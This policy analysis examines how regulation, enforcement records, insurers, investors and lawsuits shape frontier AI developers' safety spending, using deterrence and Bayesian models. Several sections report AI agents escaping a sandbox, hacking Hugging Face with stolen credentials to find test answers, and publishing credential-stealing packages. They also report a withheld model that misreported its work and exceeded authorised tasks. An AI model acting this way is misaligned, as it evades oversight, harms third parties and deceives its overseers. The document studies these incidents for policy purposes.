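Developers can revise their safety policies, which makes it harder to tell whether their safety investment has risen or fallen. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully meeting that promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. SB 53 wouldn't have prevented this, because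 it only requires a developer to follow its current framework.

The law may even encourage companies to separate what they legally promise from what they aim to do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept another for its actual policy. Zhu found that Anthropic, in its largest revision, had moved its security-audit commitments into the compliance document without telling readers of the revision where they had gone.

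California's government may know more than the public because large developers send it confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer could understate those risks if no outsider can check its account, though it describes the incentive to mislead as weak. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

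Written promises are also a poor guide to what a company will do. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, according to the index. Within six months, two of the four had paused or delayed training anyway. The companies may prefer to decide for themselves when to stop, particularly now that breaking a promise can bring legal penalties.

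### Two testing bodies, two sets of results

UK AISI and CAISI do much the same job with very different resources, which makes them a tempting comparison. In mid-2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks.)

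This is good evidence that UK AISI's work is useful. The developers had their own testers and still learned something from a government team, and they said so in documents that customers and rivals read. This is also consistent with the idea that a body with more than three times the staff can examine and find more.

The system cards are weaker evidence that CAISI's work is useless. Developers choose what to put in them, and a body that tests for national security threats may have findings that nobody wants to publish. The administration had also sidelined the center that spring. The two bodies differ in funding, political support and links to other agencies, so the cards can't show how much a larger budget alone would achieve.

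The cards also do not show any effect on spending. A developer might spend less on its own testers because a skilled government team will do part of the work for free. The public could still be safer if the government testers find problems that the company's own testers would have missed. To learn whether spending rose or fell, researchers would need to know how many people each company assigned to testing before and after it began working with the institute.

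### Other reasons to slow down

Companies mostly explain their safety decisions by citing incidents and the speed of progress. Amodei said in September that he wanted to slow the industry because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what uncontrolled agents might do (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He did not cite any regulator's action as a reason. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research and safety, said training runs would wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

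This explanation fits Anthropic's delay in November less well. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to better protect its model weights and improve its models' alignment before training began.

A comparison with Meta gives the incident theory some support. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in August, just after OpenAI's models had broken into another company. OpenAI and Meta faced the same laws, so if Meta really was speeding up, the law can't be the whole reason OpenAI slowed down.

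Employees are another source of pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so is not a neutral source, writes that once a few recruits had done so, the companies became much more interested in those practices. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. thezvi adds that applicants may praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much recruits care. But a rival that believed the praise would still have a reason to spend more on safety.

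Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety worries went mainstream after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He also notes that some people read Amodei's first essay as marketing before the share sale. The prospectus counts against that reading, because thezvi found that Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety there and made clear that it would not slow down alone.

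This reluctance to act alone is probably the best clue to what stronger oversight could change. In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model could help develop its successors. Anthropic's voluntary trial will last 14 days, about a fifth as long, though the company may extend it. The racing model predicts such a gap, because a developer that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

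### Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI plans to reuse the underlying model for later versions, so it gave up time and sales but probably kept much of the value of the training.

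This looks like a clear case of safety investment, but it is very hard to attribute to one cause. OpenAI was already in the middle of a longer stoppage. After a model in training used a network flaw to reach the internet on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which cites the company's own safety report. The company was also under political pressure. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* also reports a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents later that week and a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

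Those pressures came from politicians and a state prosecutor. None of the three news accounts of the decision mentions CAISI or the EU AI Office. The White House meeting might explain why OpenAI made its announcement that Monday, but it is a less convincing reason to give up a flagship product.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons both to hold the model back and to release it. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so customers might have punished the company for releasing it. But Anthropic launched a new model that same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to start. Holding back then was bad for business, which suggests that the concern was real.

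The incidents seem to be the most likely main cause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has tightened its requirements for training, testing and release since the Hugging Face break-in, and that this slows its releases. The company had announced stricter safeguards in August, before it shelved the model, so it did not invent this explanation afterwards to fit the decision.

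But an incident can affect safety investment partly through oversight. In the deterrence formula, a break-in raises the developer's estimate of the chance of another breach, and probably also its estimates of how much business it would lose and how likely the authorities are to act. OpenAI's internal records might help separate these effects. If the company had released an earlier model with similar test results, its standard must have changed, and the discussions behind that change would show whether anyone was worried about a regulator.

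## How does past enforcement shape what developers expect?

Developers can look up the maximum fine in a statute, but they have to estimate how likely a breach is to be detected. Their best evidence is what the oversight body did, or failed to do, about the breaches it knew of. For frontier AI, that record is very short. As of early December 2026, no authority seems to have fined a developer under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so the first few decisions could have an unusually large effect on developers' expectations.

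### How a developer could learn from the record

Suppose a developer's belief about the detection probability takes the form of a Beta(2,8) distribution, a curve that spreads belief over every value between 0 and 1. Its mean is 2/(2 + 8), or 0.20. The developer is about as confident as if it had already watched ten breaches and seen the body act on two. If it then watches *n* more breaches, and the body acts on *k* of them, Bayes' rule moves the mean to

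*(2 + k) / (10 + n)*

The table applies this to the earlier deterrence formula, with a $1 billion sanction and the same invented costs. The formula uses only the mean of the developer's belief, so uncertainty around that mean doesn't affect spending.

| What the developer sees | Mean belief | Safety spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | $104m |
| Ten breaches, no action | 0.10 | $90m |
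| Ten breaches, three actions | 0.25 | $110m |

With a $1 million sanction, spending would again barely move from $69 million, however good the record.

Early cases affect a developer's expectations most because it has little other evidence. If the body acts on the first breach, the developer's mean estimate of the probability that the body will act on a breach rises from 0.20 to 0.27. After 100 breaches that left the mean at 0.20, one more action would raise it only to 0.207, about a tenth of the earlier increase.

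A bad start also takes a long time to undo. A body that ignored ten breaches and then began acting on 30 percent of them would need 20 more breaches to bring the mean back to 0.20. If it had ignored 100, it would have to act on all of the next 25.

These numbers depend on how firm the developer's initial belief was. A Beta(20,80) belief also has a mean of 0.20, but ten ignored breaches would lower it only to 0.18. The model also assumes the body's rate of punishing breaches never changes. A sensible developer would give old cases less weight after a body gained new powers or staff, so a body that started enforcing late could regain credibility faster than the example implies. Nobody seems to have measured how likely frontier developers think punishment is.

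### The Hugging Face break-in

The most important test of AI enforcement so far began with an OpenAI experiment. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages.

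The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be hosting the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI took days to connect the attack to its own testing and announced its part on 21 July.

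Officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI briefed the European Commission before disclosing the hack publicly. A spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the hack. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold." It had injured nobody, and the law's deception clause excludes safety evaluations.

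Much of the rest is public only because OpenAI let outsiders investigate. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, examined activity from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. At the company's request, the investigators agreed not to assess whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report this to the EU AI Office and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

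It may not have had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to these results, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

Unreported incidents also affect what developers believe. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. If authorities had acted on three of them, an outsider who started with the Beta(2,8) belief and knew of 27 would estimate the detection probability at 0.14, while the company, knowing of 80, would estimate it at 0.06. These figures are only an illustration, since many of the incidents may not have broken any rule. Still, a developer that has kept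 many incidents to itself has reason to fear enforcement less than its rivals do.

### The EU AI Office's first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers and quotes the title of the request, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

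Providers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. The office also asked more than 30 companies for detailed summaries of their training data and an account of how they comply with copyright law. These companies had not published the summaries and had stayed out of the office's informal talks. Requests like these let the office build an enforcement record with little effort, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Developers probably learn less from them about how the office would handle a dangerous model.

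OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. In late July, a Commission official had said only that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

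It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Specialists therefore doubt that it applies, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, while a Commission official argues that it can apply if a model breaks out of its test and affects the EU market. The Commission's case against OpenAI may be stronger than the exemption suggests, because LawAI points out that OpenAI released one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

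The Commission had announced no breach or sanction when Hardwareluxx reported on the inquiry, but its requests should still affect what other developers expect. A developer that now expects the AI Office to examine every major incident should raise its estimate of how likely a breach is to be detected. The developer would need evidence that the office can recognise breaches and will punish them before raising that estimate much further, and the inquiry has not yet produced any.

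### California's lawsuit

California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it meant a statement in its safety report to clarify ambiguous wording in its own framework. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors often keep investigations secret, so other developers can't tell an active one from a complaint that nobody pursued.

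It is also unclear how many incident reports the Office of Emergency Services has received. SB 53 provides only for an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. An absence of reports could mean that no incident has met the high threshold, or that companies have failed to report some that did.

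California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but under older laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, and obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

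OpenAI told NPR that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI companies named in the suit would together owe $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but its narrow definitions probably made it hard to use here. The larger threat to OpenAI is that the state also wants the court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

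The suit shows why the detection probability shouldn't be estimated from AI statutes alone. A developer that read only SB 53 would have concluded that the Hugging Face break-in carried almost no legal risk in California. Bonta has also said that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

It is harder to tell whether the threat of enforcement changed what OpenAI spent. The company said it was "investing significantly more" to intervene faster when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It seems to have said this in late August, before Bonta announced his formal investigation in September. But according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition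 of 15 states had already demanded answers from OpenAI, so the company may well have expected legal trouble.

Some of the investment seems to have been real. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not know in July that it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. When an agent escaped during training on 20 September, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

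Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The company had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It may now expect tougher rules whatever it does. If so, it gains from a law that imposes the same costs on its rivals.

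### Consumer and privacy cases

Authorities have more experience pursuing AI companies over harm to users. In August 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children. A month later, Bonta was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

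Other states were less willing to wait. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harms they attribute to ChatGPT (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026 over sexually explicit images connected with its Grok tool, under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*).

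Courts and tribunals have overturned some fines against AI companies. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over its handling of personal data, and a court in Rome overturned the fine in March 2026. Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, £7.5 million in 2022, after first proposing about £17 million. A tribunal overturned that fine in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal disagreed about jurisdiction in 2025, more than three years after the fine.

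Developers can learn from these cases to discount the fines that regulators announce. If they expect courts to strike down half of all fines, a detection probability of 0.20 deters them only as much as 0.10 would if every fine were upheld. In the example with a $1 billion sanction, safety spending falls from $104 million to $90 million. A defeat over jurisdiction can weaken deterrence even more, because it may leave a whole class of conduct outside the regulator's authority. If a court ruled that the AI Act does not cover tests before release, developers could largely stop worrying about EU fines for incidents like these.

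### Persuade first or punish early?

Shortly before the AI Office gained its new powers, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. But a Commission official said the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

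The belief model supports Touzet's view on timing, since early actions change expectations most. But imposing a large fine quickly would be risky, because if it later failed in court, developers would expect weaker enforcement. A large fine could also provoke a political backlash. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that it would pay "a very big price".

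The theory of responsive regulation combines the two approaches. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If a company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspending or revoking the company's licence. It moves back down once the company cooperates.

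Persuasion takes few resources, and many companies comply for reasons other than fear. Punishing a company that was already willing to comply may make it resentful and secretive. But persuasion works partly because the company knows what will happen if it refuses. UK AISI and its US counterpart can only persuade, while the AI Office has almost the full range of enforcement options, from informal talks to withdrawing a model from the market.

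On this theory, the Commission is right to begin with dialogue, and the letter's signatories are right that developers must believe penalties will follow if dialogue fails. The AI Office seems to have followed the pyramid so far, because it sent formal requests after voluntary documents proved inadequate. California's lawsuit also fits if the state's account of OpenAI's obstruction is true. A better test will be how the AI Office responds if a developer gives it an incomplete answer. If it only asks again, other developers will have good reason to doubt that it will ever go further.

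Frontier AI is a difficult case for responsive regulation because the theory relies on repeated encounters between regulator and company. If a factory ignores a warning, the regulator can fine it the following month, usually before anything terrible happens. If an AI model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the first serious breach might be the catastrophe. In such cases, it would be safer to start near the top of the enforcement pyramid, with an order to delay or restrict the model, and to use persuasion for problems that the developer can still fix.

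Another disadvantage of quiet persuasion is that rivals cannot see it. If the office privately settles ten breaches, the developers involved learn that it is watching, but others may see ten breaches without any action and lower their estimate of the chance of enforcement from 0.20 to 0.10. Publishing the outcome, including any binding commitments the provider made, would prevent much of this drop, because other developers would see that the office had acted, even without a fine.

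Visible enforcement can also discourage developers from reporting incidents. California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and another company might conclude that it should disclose less. Suppose a developer expects a sanction *R* if it reports an incident and *H* if it hides one and an authority finds out, which happens with probability *q*. Looking only at sanctions, it will report when

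*R < q × H*

If *q* is 0.2, the sanction for hiding an incident has to be more than five times the sanction for reporting it. SB 53's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, so a developer that expected to lose more than $200,000 by reporting would do better to stay silent.

LawAI suggests protecting companies that report incidents from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. The EU's Code of Practice goes part of the way by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Full protection would keep companies from being punished for honesty, but it would also excuse carelessness. A better rule might reduce sanctions for companies that report promptly and keep the heaviest fines for those that conceal incidents.

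## Do markets reward safety when oversight is weak?

Markets reward the kinds of safety that paying customers notice. They do much less to prevent harm to outsiders, and much of their pressure depends on information that public bodies collect or force companies to publish.

In the deterrence formula, the market's reaction to a breach is part of *L*, the developer's own loss. Where penalties are as small as California's, a developer's safety budget depends mostly on who else can make a breach expensive.

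### Businesses that build on a model

A business that uses an AI model to serve its customers often pays for the model's mistakes. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, as aicentral recounts in *The coverage gap*. This gives the business a reason to make the model safer, or to pay the developer to do so.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models how strong that reason is. One developer sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, measured in data points *n*, and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm adds *k* data points of its own training, and the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

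*a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, and *β* measures how quickly training prevents them. The exponent *ρ* is below one because the developer's general data helps a firm less than the firm's own data does.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from its rivals. Because part of its gain comes from its rivals' losses, competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The table applies the paper's formulas with *β* = 1 and assumes that the firms do some of the training themselves.

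| Competing firms | Excess safety training, products half interchangeable | Excess safety training, products 90% interchangeable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 53% | 107% |
| 10 | 100% | 189% |

This is excessive only from the industry's point of view, because profits don't include harm to consumers. More rivals also reduce profits. When products are half interchangeable, going from two firms to ten lowers the level of safety the firms aim for by a third, even though that level exceeds the one that would maximize their joint profits by a wider margin than with two firms.

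The developer, by contrast, trains the model too little, because it earns money from safety only through its fee and bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the firms. If it charges a flat subscription, has half the bargaining power and *ρ* is 0.5, it does only a quarter of the training that would maximize joint profit. As long as the firms still train the model themselves, they make up the difference, so the product is as safe as it would be at the joint optimum, but making it safe costs more. If they leave all the training to the developer, the product can be less safe than at the joint optimum.

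In this model, making the developer liable for some of the losses that firms already bear would change only the fee, because the developer would pass the cost on. Making it liable for harm that nobody had previously paid for would raise its safety investment, provided training can prevent that harm and the added cost doesn't shrink the market too much.

The model assumes perfect enforcement and covers only frequent, lower-impact errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. Even its unregulated market depends partly on government, because *b* includes regulatory penalties as well as lost reputation. With *β* = 1, halving *b* cuts the firms' target level of safety by 29 percent.

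There is little evidence on what real buyers demand. Amodei has said that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), but he has a commercial interest in saying so because he sells such models. Sales in 2026 don't obviously support him. thezvi writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and mostly blames the quality of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests, so neither company had a clean record, but performance seems to have mattered more to buyers than safety.

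### When users stop checking

Customers can punish developers only for the failures they discover. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated interactions between users and developers in which checking costs money, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt the product, some never do, and others check the developer's behaviour and stop using the product if it is unsafe. Users following two of the strategies check every round at first, then only occasionally after a run of good or bad behaviour.

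In the main example, users and developers meet for 10 rounds. A developer earns 4 in each round that a user adopts its product, and safety costs it 0.5, so a safe developer earns 3.5 per round. If the penalty for an unsafe product is only 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks. A user who checks leaves after the first round, so the developer averages only 0.39 per round from that user. Being unsafe is therefore more profitable only if at least 89 percent of users never check, which means a small minority of careful users can protect everyone else.

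Each user would rather leave the checking to others. With a safe developer, a user who never checks gets the full benefit of 4, while one who always checks gets 4 minus the cost of checking. So as long as the product stays safe, more users stop checking. Once fewer than about 11 percent check, the developer can profit by cutting safety and leaving users with the risk.

The model has three possible long-run outcomes. If an unsafe product is still better than nothing and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, people keep using the unsafe product. If the unsafe product does users more harm than good, they can abandon it while developers keep making it unsafe. An outcome where everyone uses safe products is stable only when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, which is 0.5 in this example.

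Low checking costs can partly make up for a weak penalty. With the penalty at 0.1, simulated developers became safe when checking cost little, alternated between safe and unsafe when it cost 0.5, and became mostly unsafe when it cost 1. Simulated users who learned by trial and error did better because some kept checking. In the version with the most experimentation, 56 percent of developers were still safe when checking cost 2, which was half of what a user gained from a safe product.

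A public body that publishes its test results makes checking easier for everyone. This is probably the strongest argument that even a body without legal powers can affect the market. However, the model treats users as alike and leaves out incidents that only some people can see. An ordinary customer cannot affordably test whether an AI system would help someone build a biological weapon, and would seldom be the victim if it did.

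### Investors

Investors who expect accidents to reduce profits should pay less for a careless company's shares. To do that, they need to know what the company spends on safety and what its tests find. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while its rival SpaceX's devotes 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

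Those pages don't help much in comparing companies. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that an earlier draft described the returns on safety investment as unclear but stated a belief that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. Investors also have little data on safety spending. The closest thing to a spending figure came from a separate disclosure in September, when Anthropic said that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research had gone to safety in a single sample week in July.

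Share prices offer almost no direct evidence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time of the Hugging Face break-in, so nobody can measure how much it would have cost their shareholders. Anthropic's third-quarter results offer an indirect comparison. Revenue grew 45 percent in three months, more slowly than before, and thezvi estimates from prediction markets that the news lowered the company's value by about 4 percent, or $40 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be about $1 billion for Anthropic, based on its revenue in the year to September. Prediction markets are a rough guide, but investors can clearly punish a company far more than a regulator can. In this case they punished slower growth, which a safety delay would also cause.

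Public shareholders couldn't force Anthropic to be more careful. A single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public investors will have no voice in how the company is run. That control could also let the founders pay for safety against shareholders' wishes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against its stated purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this status could make some investors value the shares less.

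The prospectus also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. If so, a careless developer's rivals bear part of the loss, even if they were careful themselves. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so the worst outcomes may not affect prices.

### Insurers

An insurer has to identify careless developers before it can charge them more. Insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely an AI system is to make errors, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls a "de facto audit". But the policies are small. The reinsurer Munich Re covers model errors up to $50 million, while specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says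 these developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $5 million to an AI error. If the errors are independent, their insurer expects to pay $50 million a year and will almost never pay more than $110 million. If the businesses all rely on a model whose errors hit all of them at once, the insurer still expects to pay $50 million a year on average, but it has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $5 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but he called this kind of shared failure a systemic risk, according to aicentral. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic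 AI incident (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering harm from generative AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A lawyer cited in Jergler's (2026) *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. AIG has asked too, but told regulators it had no plans to apply them yet. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts similar exclusions in other policies, including those that protect directors and officers.

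A blanket exclusion does not reward safety directly, because it treats businesses that use careful developers the same as those that use careless ones. It may still help indirectly, because a business that has to pay for its own AI losses has a stronger reason to demand a safer model (a larger *b* in the supply-chain model). But the business could also use less AI, the danger that Allen (2026) stresses in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Until now there has often been no price signal. Aon estimates that over 90 percent of insured AI risk is in policies that neither mention nor exclude it.

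### Employees

Employees know more about a developer's safety work than any customer, and replacing them is expensive. Anthropic had about $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee in September 2026, according to thezvi. Its staff also hold special shares that let them, together with the founders, overrule the trust meant to protect the company's mission, which gives them more formal influence than public shareholders have.

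The best evidence that employees use this influence is still based on timing. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported an industrywide slowdown after an Anthropic employee put the chance that AI could kill all humans at 10 percent. The Hugging Face break-in had also happened by then, so the warning was not the only pressure on the executives. Employees are less likely than insurers or customers to ignore harm to strangers, but many own shares in their company and would lose money if it fell behind.

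### Private lawsuits

Lawsuits can help people who never bought the product. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI-generated search summary falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued it. The company says customers cancelled contracts worth $25 million. In November 2025, victims and their relatives filed seven product liability cases against OpenAI over psychological harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025).

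These plaintiffs can point to a particular injury, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims who can sue, and if one does happen, the company responsible may be unable to pay for the damage. To get around this, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They asked the court to stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. Such an order would work much like a regulator's and would bind five rivals at once.

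The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with computer systems. They also say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That claim probably matters because private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The case is too new to show whether a court would grant such an order.

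### Do markets replace oversight or depend on it?

Private parties can sometimes do without a public body's findings. The firms that avoided Madoff did their own checks while the SEC missed the fraud. AI insurers run their own tests, and developers can hire private evaluators. But an AI developer's customers rarely see a warning sign as visible as Madoff's returns, which looked too good to be true.

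The nonprofits' lawsuit shows how much private pressure can depend on public rules. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about their risks. Anthropic therefore disclosed that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and the nonprofits quoted the disclosure in their complaint (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The complaint also cites California's public policy on frontier AI and a state law that stops developers from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it causes. Similarly, the government supplied the information in OSHA's press releases, and unions applied much of the pressure.

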